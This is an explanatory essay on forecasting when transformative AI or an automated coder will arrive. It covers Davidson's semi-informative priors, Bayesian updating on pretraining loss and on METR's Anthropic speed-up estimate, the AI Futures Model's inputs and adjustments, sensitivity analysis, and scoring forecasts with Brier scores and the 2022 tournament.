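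The ancient ambitions suggest a different starting date as well as a different f. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there have been about 7,000 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is around 0.2% whatever f is. But far less technological progress happened in a Bronze Age year than in a recent one. When Davidson weighted each year by its progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 trials. With an f of 1/300, this gave a forecast of 3.1%, not far below the original 4.2%.

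A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or treatments that let people outrun ageing. This is a good test of the prior, because if ten fields each had a 1% chance of success every year, about one transformative technology would arrive per decade. Davidson had anticipated the problem and expected less than half that rate, so he set the upper limit of 1/100 in the table. He put little trust in the exact figure, though, because it is hard to say how many such fields there are.

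Another commenter on the same post thought the prior should favor earlier dates. The commenter reasoned that interest in AI timelines grows as AGI gets closer, so a randomly chosen person asking about them probably lives close to its arrival. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of AGI. The argument requires readers to treat themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who will ever ask, including people not yet born, and it would have misled everyone who used it in earlier decades of growth.

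A more basic objection is to the idea of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, repeated attempts with a fixed chance of success, like tosses of a biased coin. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that AGI has no clear-cut first trial, that giving one a probability makes no sense, and that the resulting prior is "useless".

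Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of coin tosses. He tried a version of his model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success in 1957 almost impossible. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%, as implied by an f of 1/300. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The model's unrealistic treatment of the early years therefore makes fairly little difference to the forecast, but this doesn't answer a critic who also doubts that anyone in 1956 could have sensibly estimated the chance of success within a hundred years.

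### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. In one variant, Davidson counts a trial each time the total number of years researchers have spent on AI grows by 1%. In another, he counts a trial each time the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system grows by 1%. He uses percentages because he doesn't know, even to within a factor of ten, how much effort AGI will take.

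In the calculation based on researchers, he chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had been growing about 11% a year, and at that rate each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past years therefore become 160, and the 16 future years become 40. The formula then gives 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

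Computation had grown even faster, and Davidson expected this to continue, so his central forecast in the computation variant was higher still. That forecast gives half its weight to models that start counting only when AI developers could afford a brain's worth of computation, which removes most of the failures.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
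| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, he gave each type of trial an initial weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updated these weights by Bayes' rule, so versions in which AGI was likely before 2020 lost weight. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% for 2036. He acknowledged that he had set the initial weights by intuition.

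Davidson warned that people who had already allowed for the rapid growth of AI research when choosing f should give more weight to calendar years, to avoid counting that growth twice. Double counting is hard to avoid because everyone who chooses an f today knows what has happened since 1956, and setting that knowledge aside requires another thought experiment. Davidson also sometimes judged an input by whether the final probability looked reasonable. This is a sensible check for mistakes, but it lets the answer influence the prior, which is what Yudkowsky had complained about.

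### What "not yet" leaves out

The only result that enters Davidson's calculation each year is whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, but the calendar-year version counts 2026 only as the seventieth failure. With an f of 1/300, the yearly chance falls from 1/369 to 1/370, the same drop as if AI researchers had achieved nothing all year. In the computation version, a year of very fast growth in computation counts as many failures, but it also gives a forecaster reason to expect more trials in the years ahead.

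The yearly chance falls very slightly, and the forecast for a fixed date drops mainly because less time remains. The calendar-year version would now give a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2%. Davidson calculated that his overall forecast would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. If the 8% were spread evenly over the 16 years, losing five of them would lower it to 5.5%, and the rest of the drop would come from the extra failures.

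He listed this limitation, noting that for some people the missing evidence about how close AGI is would be the most important kind. He intended the prior as a starting point for people to update. A reader in 2026 who quotes the 8% as a forecast has not updated it on that evidence.

### Weighing a fall in pretraining loss

Evidence requires an observation that could have turned out differently. A good candidate is a model's loss from pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the company's losses on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms,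 as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99, compared with 47% at a loss of 0.76.

Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 did far better than GPT-5.2. OpenAI describes the change as a steep acceleration in 2026.

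Suppose a reader gave TAI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 before hearing this. To update, they have to estimate how probable such an acceleration was if TAI will arrive by then, and how probable it was if TAI will come later or never. If they estimate 30% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the odds go from 3:7 to 4.5:7, and their belief rises to 39%. If they estimate 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, the odds become 9:7, and their belief rises to 56%. The 17-point difference comes entirely from how likely they think the acceleration was if TAI does not arrive by 2035.

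The case for a high ratio is that short timelines often assume AI will speed up its own development, so progress should start to accelerate some time before TAI arrives. Pachocki says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. Companies can make investments that produce large gains in 2026 whether TAI is five or fifty years away.

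Loss is also an uncertain guide to how far away transformative AI is. Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely moved, because the gains came from later stages of training and from letting models reason before answering. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without a way to make such predictions, forecasters can learn from a falling loss that something is improving quickly, but little about how much further it has to go.

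The shape of the graph may also be an artifact, a concern Toby Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that the test data set is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. An artifact would be equally likely under short and long timelines, so this possibility pulls the ratio toward 1. If there were a 10% chance of seeing an apparent acceleration for this reason alone, the reader's 30% and 10% would become 37% and 19%, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.9, and the belief would rise to only 45%.

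All this makes a ratio of 1.5 easier to defend than 3. Someone could still argue for 3 if their version of long timelines had predicted that pretraining would stall. Erdil expected AI to improve quickly in some ways while other weaknesses took decades to fix. For someone with that view, the acceleration was never very unlikely, so the ratio should be close to 1.

### Two observations with one cause

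In the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice its earlier rate. A reader who gives each observation a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies them gets odds of 27:7, or a probability of 79%. That calculation is right only if the two observations are independent given the timeline. In a world with long timelines, for example, learning that OpenAI had accelerated must not make it more likely that Anthropic had too.

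It surely does. The two companies build similar systems, draw on the same published research and started relying on coding AIs at around the same time. The correct rule is

combined ratio = ratio for the first observation × ratio for the second, given the first.

Suppose the reader thinks that once OpenAI had accelerated, Anthropic had an 80% chance of doing so under short timelines and a 60% chance under long ones. The second ratio is then 1.33 instead of 3, the combined ratio is 4, and the belief rises to 63%. The two speed-ups may not have identical causes. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out more computation as the source of Anthropic's speed-up, whereas OpenAI attributes its own partly to more computation. The Anthropic result therefore adds some evidence, but much less than it would have on its own.

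An earlier acceleration shows the same problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of AI capability showed faster progress from around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers had made several related changes within a few months, such as training more heavily by trial and error and having models do more computation before answering. Multiplying likelihood ratios for the three measures would therefore count much of the same evidence three times. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions.

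The estimate should also account for observations that point the other way, such as Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI, which fell short of the forecasts. If that shortfall was only two thirds as likely under short timelines as under long ones, given the other evidence, it lowers the 63% to 53%. People who update on every acceleration but explain away every disappointment will end up nearly certain of short timelines even if timelines are long.

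### Counting other people's opinions

Other people's forecasts are evidence too, but it is easy to count the same observation twice when using them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol all start at 30%. Ann makes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 56%. Ben has seen nothing but trusts Ann, so he also says 56%. Carol hears both numbers, assumes they reflect separate observations, and multiplies her odds by 3 twice, which takes her to 79%. If Ann then treats Carol's forecast as independent evidence, she multiplies her own odds by 9 and reaches 92%. The group still has only one observation, which justifies 56%.

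Real forecasters face a milder version of this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic moved many people toward shorter timelines. A newcomer who sees a dozen respected forecasters shorten their timelines in the same month may be seeing a dozen reactions to one document. Most readers can't examine the report's main evidence. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share in the speed-up, and METR admits that this forces people to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly because he had already made large updates, which is the right response for someone who has already counted most of what a report contains.

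Shared inputs cause the same problem between models. Davidson's computation variant uses Cotra's draft for future prices and spending, so his 8% and her 18% for 2036 are not independent estimates. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so his forecast for AC includes some of Lifland's opinion. Averaging Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's therefore gives Lifland's opinion extra weight.

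Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two numbers, one for their own view, based on the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves, and one for their all-things-considered forecast, which also allows for what other people think. Kokotajlo did something like this when he gave both 99% and 90% for the Compute Fairy. In the example, Ben's own view would be 30%, so Carol would see that he had nothing to add to Ann's observation, and she would stop at 56%.

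People who want to pool what a group knows need each member's own view, whereas someone deciding what to fund should normally act on the forecast that takes everyone's views into account. Reporting only that forecast hides disagreement, because members who all defer to one another will seem to agree even if their own reasoning would lead them to very different dates.

Nobody's view is entirely their own. People who work together read the same papers and hear the same arguments, and few could say which of their intuitions came from a colleague. Writing down forecasts before seeing anyone else's, as the eight Oxford researchers did in 2017, at least stops people from adjusting to one another's numbers.

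## Recording judgements so that others can change them

Forecasters who write down their dates separately can see that they disagree, but not which beliefs they disagree about. To find out, they have to publish the judgements behind their dates in a form that lets other people replace one and see what changes. The most thorough attempt so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which the group published in December 2025 and revised in April and August 2026.

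### What goes into the AI Futures Model

The model tracks effective compute. The gain from better algorithms, which it calls software efficiency or S, comes from research, and

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Throughput depends on coding labor and on the computation available for experiments, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. The growth rate of S is proportional to

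research effort / S^β,

where β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Each time S doubles, research effort must grow by a factor of 2^β to keep progress at the same rate.

As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding tasks, so the company completes experiments faster and improves its software sooner, which raises effective compute again. To estimate when AC would arrive, the December version extended METR's time horizons to the length an AC would need, then calculated when a company would have enough effective compute to reach that horizon.

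The group says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of computation and staff | Past data, with a judged slowdown |
| Present doubling time of time horizons | METR's measurements, with a judgement about which years count |
| Whether doublings get quicker | Judged |
| Time horizon an AC needs | Judged |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Inferred from how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
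| Speed-up from unlimited coding labor | Judged, with a 90% interval from 2x to about 200x |

Anyone can change these inputs on a public website and get a new forecast. The site's main sliders control the five inputs with the largest effects, and a user who rejects faster-than-exponential growth can choose an exponential trend or one that slows down. One early user still found the number of inputs overwhelming and said using the model meant trusting whoever had estimated them.

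Flagging the weakest input helps with this because it shows readers which number to question first. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* page, which presents another compute-based forecast, calls one input perhaps the most subjective of all. That input depends on how quickly trained people can tell a model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI took its range from an internal poll, with a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

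Kokotajlo, Lifland and, since August, Halstead each have their own set of inputs. A reader of the April update asked what explained the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland, and with separate sets anyone can look for the answer by swapping one value at a time. In December, for instance, Kokotajlo thought an AC would need an 80% time horizon of three years, while Lifland's estimate was about 130 years, which is 5.4 doublings more. At the doubling time of 5.5 months that both then used, Lifland's higher requirement would delay the AC by two and a half years, or less if doublings get quicker.

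The April revision shows how recording an input makes a change of mind easier to follow. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland his to 4.5, because newly tested models had continued the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the wait for an AC is proportional to the doubling time, the new doubling time accounts for about a year of that move, and everything else accounts for less than half a year. Readers can check the new doubling time against METR's data, but the lower horizon rests mostly on his impression of one model.

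### Adjustments in writing

The forecasters don't adopt the model's output as their own view. They publish it beside their all-things-considered forecast and explain the difference.

| Forecaster and date | Model's output | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median for AC in late 2030 | Median in mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile for AC in 2062 | 90th percentile in 2085 |
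| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% chance of AC by January 2030 | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Nearly 90% chance of AC by January 2035 | 80% |

Lifland's main reason for the later dates was that the model probably contained mistakes and left things out. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the model's 2025 predecessor, and by December he thought his own later date looked better than the predecessor's. He also chose later dates because he suspected that training data might run short, whereas the model assumes that progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms. Someone who expects plenty of data would want to undo only that part of the adjustment, and can do so only if each reason has its own number.

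Writing the adjustment down also shows where a disagreement comes from. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's final medians in December were about two and a half years apart. The medians the model gave with each forecaster's inputs were only about a year apart. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, so the rest of the gap, more than half of it, came from Lifland's adjustment. A reader could not tell this from the final dates alone.

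Halstead thought the model was too confident. According to the AI Futures Project, he had reasons to expect both faster and slower progress than the model predicted. Preliminary results suggested that AI's research taste was better than the group had assumed, and he expected more investment in computation than was built into the model. But poor judgement or misaligned behavior in AI might become the bottleneck, and unknown problems would probably cause delays.

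His two cuts double the chance that AC arrives after January 2035, from about 10% to 20%, though they look modest. They are equivalent to giving the model a weight of six sevenths and giving one seventh to a view on which AC can't arrive before 2030 and has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. A critic can argue more easily about whether one seventh is enough for that view than about a vague sense that the model is overconfident.

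For the period after AC, Halstead wrote his adjustments as rules. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so he gave each simulated future a maximum time from AC to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The maximum was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each simulated future a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Others can change rules like these and rerun the simulation, which they can't do with a curve drawn by eye.

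In December, the model gave a substantial chance that AC was more than five years away, but Kokotajlo felt intuitively that it wasn't. He gave three reasons to trust this intuition: coding AIs had improved enormously in one year, AI had repeatedly passed what critics had called the limits of deep learning, and an earlier forecast of his, based almost entirely on intuition, had turned out well. But he thought the intuition was probably wrong this time and mostly went with the model. He kept its median and widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

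The written account shows that he had considered his intuition, though someone who saw only his median would conclude that it had made no difference. The account also shows that part of his evidence was private, and he said that this part pointed toward somewhat shorter timelines.

### Which input matters most

The August update's three-number model is small enough to show how sensitivity analysis works. Kokotajlo's estimates for uplift and the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus one) put AC about 21 months away. The simplest analysis changes one input and leaves the others alone:

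| Change | Months until AC | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (2x today, doubling every 5 months, 20x at AC) | 21.2 | – |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 32.8 | +11.6 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13.3 | −7.9 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 14.9 | −6.4 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | 24.8 | +3.5 |

The forecast depends most on present uplift, and it is more sensitive to uplift when uplift is small. If uplift were 1.04x, the bottom of METR's measured range, AC would be 44 months away. Raising it from 1.04x to 1.2x brings AC nearly a year closer, while raising it from 4x to 5x brings AC two months closer. A study that could tell a very small uplift from a fairly small one would improve this forecast a great deal.

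Bias in the data affects the inputs differently. If Anthropic's employees always report three times their true gain, the forecaster's estimate of present uplift will be too high, but the exaggeration won't affect the doubling time, because it inflates the earlier and later figures by the same factor. The surveys are therefore better evidence for the speed of the trend than for its current level, unless employees have been exaggerating more over time.

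Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs are related. Anyone who trusts the employees should accept both the 4x and the 3.5-month doubling time. AC is then 9.3 months away, whereas adding the two differences in the table gives 6.9. Kokotajlo faced a harder version of this problem in December. Replacing faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth delayed his date for AC by five years, to 2034. He doubted that he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because anyone who changes their mind about the shape of the curve would probably also reinterpret what a given time horizon means.

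A whole-model analysis varies all the inputs at once and asks how much of the spread in dates comes from each. As an illustration, take these 80% ranges, with the inputs independent of each other:

| Input | 80% range | Share of the variance in dates |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today | 1.25x to 5x | 48% |
| Doubling time of the gain | 3 to 7 months | 34% |
| Uplift at AC | 10.5x to 39x | 12% |
| Combined effects | – | 6% |

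The standard deviation of the wait is about 11 months, and learning today's uplift exactly would cut it to about 8. But which input matters most depends on the ranges the forecaster chooses to express their uncertainty. If today's uplift were known to be between 1.5x and 3x, the doubling time would account for 57% of the variance and become the better thing to measure.

Public models can include both kinds of analysis. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's takeoff model, let users enter their own inputs. It also included a rough ranking of the inputs by importance and a summary of 10,000 simulated futures.

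Coding uplift, the key input, is still poorly measured. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If 12x were the true coding uplift, Kokotajlo's other inputs would put AC four months away. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

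### Three methods and one forecaster

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his August date because time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue had all led to it "independently".

The three estimates were independent in that they used different measurements (time horizons, uplift and revenue), so an error in METR's tasks wouldn't affect Anthropic's revenue figures. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and each method needs at least one guess that could move the date a long way. For revenue, he had to guess how much the leading AI company would be earning when AC arrived. His median growth rate was 5x to 7x a year, so a tenfold change in the revenue guess moves the date by more than a year. The growth rate was also partly intuitive, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and he expected that growth to slow.

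The group knew that its existing views might have influenced these choices. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo said he had just guessed the inputs, without working out the resulting date in his head.

This precaution makes deliberate tuning unlikely, and disclosing the exception makes it more valuable. It does less to counter expectations that a forecaster has held for years. Someone who expects AC in about two years will tend to find a high present uplift, a short doubling time and a low revenue threshold plausible, even without doing any calculations. A stricter test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method, without knowing the others' dates.

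The three methods also share the rest of the model, including its projection of effective compute. If effective compute grew 30% faster than projected, all three would give earlier dates and still agree. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against an error in one of the three measurements, but no evidence against an error in the shared part of the model.

### Rerunning the model in November 2026

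An error of that kind seems to have appeared within three months. The August model had assigned very little probability to a speed-up as large as the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Because they had kept the August distributions, they could update by filtering. They left the inputs alone and kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. This is Bayes' rule carried out by deletion, since each set of inputs survives in proportion to how often it predicted what happened. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers:

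| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model, filtered for a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-ups that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because, in the median future that survived the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The forecast moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, which implies slower growth between the two dates.

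Filtering on a surprising observation can mislead, because if the model leaves out the real cause, the surviving futures match the data for some other reason, and what they imply about 2027 may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion. The estimate is also rough. METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3x to 3x, and if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, AI's contribution could be anything from about 1.2x to 2.6x. A filter set to 1.7x treats the middle of that range as if METR had measured it exactly.

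Readers can rerun the filter with a different number, but Anthropic's redactions leave them little way to check METR's. That number is the model's most influential input and a judgement about private data, so publishing the model doesn't help much. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

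In their written adjustments, Lifland and Halstead had both moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown problems. The surprise was a reason to move them earlier, and Lifland's median for SAR went from about 2030 to 2027. One case can't show that their rule was bad, but it favors Kokotajlo's choice in December to widen his distribution in both directions.

### Putting one person's inputs into another person's model

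Swapping inputs can also show how much each assumption contributes to a disagreement between people who have never worked together. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's distribution for the computation that TAI requires, but replaced her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms with superforecasters' answers from a 2022 tournament. The model then gave TAI a chance of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given nearly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

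Interpolating between the new figures puts the median in the late 2080s, about 35 years after hers. Kokotajlo's best-known change to the same model, assigning an 80% chance to 10³⁵ FLOP being enough, had moved the median by about ten years. The debate about biological anchors had focused on the compute requirement, but replacing the growth assumptions made a much larger difference.

The superforecasters answered questions about costs and algorithms, and many of them might have rejected Cotra's compute requirement or her whole approach, so the 20% is not their own forecast of TAI. It also depends on the accuracy of the growth forecasts, some of which soon proved much too low. The exercise does show that someone can accept everything Cotra believed about brains and evolution and still expect TAI several decades later than she did.

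The AI Futures Project used the same technique on itself in December. With Lifland's median inputs, the time horizon method in the 2025 predecessor gave a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model gave December 2031. Changing one part at a time, the group divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full automation of coding | 2 years |
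| New estimates of inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computation that experiments need | 1 year |

The group concluded that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. A reader who saw only that the forecast had moved five years might have assumed that AI had progressed more slowly than the forecasters expected.

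### Finding the crux

Input swapping needs a model that both sides can use. When they don't have one, they can look for a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed ways of finding such questions, in which each forecaster estimates how likely a development is and says what they would believe if it did or didn't happen.

Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 20%. They consider whether a controlled study will find a coding uplift above 5x by the end of 2027.

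| | Expects TAI sooner | Expects TAI later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a study finds this | 60% | 20% |
| TAI by 2035 if it does | 85% | 60% |
| TAI by 2035 if it doesn't | 47.5% | 10% |

They are now 50 points apart. A positive result would narrow the gap to 25 points, and a negative one would narrow it to 37.5. Averaging their probabilities gives a positive result a 40% chance, so they should expect to end up 32.5 points apart, which makes the question a good crux. A different question might move both of them up by 15 points and leave the gap unchanged. That question would be worth asking to get a better forecast, but it wouldn't help them settle their disagreement.

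In 2023 the institute tried this with people worried about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and people who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. The groups found some questions on which their expectations differed, but learning the answer to even the best question due to be settled by 2030 would close only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen later in the century.

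Timelines should be easier, because people with short ones expect dramatic events within a few years and will have to lengthen their timelines if those events don't happen. People with long timelines make fewer near-term predictions that could fail, and the example in the table works only because the second forecaster would move from 20% to 60% after one study. The method depends on forecasters saying honestly and accurately how far they would move, and they may find reasons not to move that far once the result is in.

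### Saying in advance what would change a forecast

Forecasters can reduce that temptation by publishing their intended updates. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025, along with his distribution:

| Evidence | Intended change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark trends continue at the same pace or accelerate | Shorter timelines | Time horizons kept up their fast growth, and he shortened his timelines in April |
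| AI revenue grows at least 4x in 2026, or at most 2x | Shorter, or longer | Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year in early 2026 |
| A reliable trend in coding uplift appears | New inputs, and perhaps a model centered on uplift | The August version gave uplift the most weight, although its trend came from employee surveys |

He had thought the benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, so their continued growth was a real test. His later revisions went in the directions he had announced, and readers can verify this without relying on his memory of his earlier views.

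The list gives directions but no sizes. A fuller version would give a probability for each case, and the probabilities would have to balance:

belief now = chance of the evidence × belief with it + chance of no evidence × belief without it.

Suppose someone gives AC a 30% chance by 2028, thinks there is a 40% chance that revenue will grow 4x, and says that such growth would raise their belief to 45%. They are then committed to 20% if revenue grows more slowly, because 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30. People often say what would make them more confident but haven't noticed how much the opposite result would lower their confidence.

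One of Kokotajlo's remarks seems to conflict with this rule. He wrote that he would soon know more about the private information he had, and that he expected to update toward shorter timelines. A person who expects to raise a probability should normally raise it now. The remark could still be consistent with the rule if he foresaw a likely small move toward shorter timelines and an unlikely large move toward longer ones, but he didn't say so.

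The evidence may also never arrive. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have more or less given up on measuring time horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs so much more. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or accelerating toward infinity. The difficulties that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 suggest that he was right to worry. A forecaster who names an indicator should therefore also name a substitute, as Kokotajlo did by naming uplift and revenue.

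When a forecast lacks detail, other people can supply it. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a version that events could prove right or wrong, and describes what would have to happen along the way for it to be likely. It judges the prediction unlikely, but gives Anthropic some credit for making one at all.

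Intermediate predictions are useful because they show which belief was wrong. Redwood Research later compared AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check with its horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon on easy-to-check tasks had earlier been predicted, in writing, to be about four times as long, but it turned out to be about twenty times as long. If only a final date had been recorded, it would have been easy to see that progress was surprising but much harder to trace the surprise to a particular mistake.

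Most people had no such record when METR's report on Anthropic came out in November. Zvi Mowshowitz thought many of those who changed their forecasts were belatedly reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project could answer, because its August distributions included a probability for a speed-up of that size. People who had published only a median had to reconstruct their expectations after seeing the result.

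## Checking judgement against outcomes

Once events settle a question, anyone can score the forecasts recorded for it. One measure is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them occur. Crowds are fairly well calibrated on ordinary subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

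A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but can't tell anyone when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecaster distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

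| Did it happen? | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | 0.11 | | 0.22 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three questions but scored worse overall because of one confident mistake.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 50% or 90% instead raises that to 0.25. Without the squaring, saying 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and saying 100% would give 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

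A timeline forecast can be scored on only one outcome, the date of arrival, and the years before that date provide very little evidence. Suppose one person gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. If AC doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second person is only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Until the milestone arrives, the only way to learn much about forecasters' skill is to score them on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark results.

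### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months collecting predictions from 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who worked in teams and competed for prizes for good written reasons. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI:

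| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the first three rows give the probability of a score at least as high as the actual result, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average about 50% on such questions, because half of all results should exceed the forecaster's median.

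The experts also had shorter timelines than the superforecasters, so the more these results raise trust in the experts, the more reason there is to expect transformative AI soon. The experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes have largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they are treated as a single observation with a ratio of about 3, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally would move to 75% in favor of the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 and would move that reader to 98%, but it treats the outcomes as independent.

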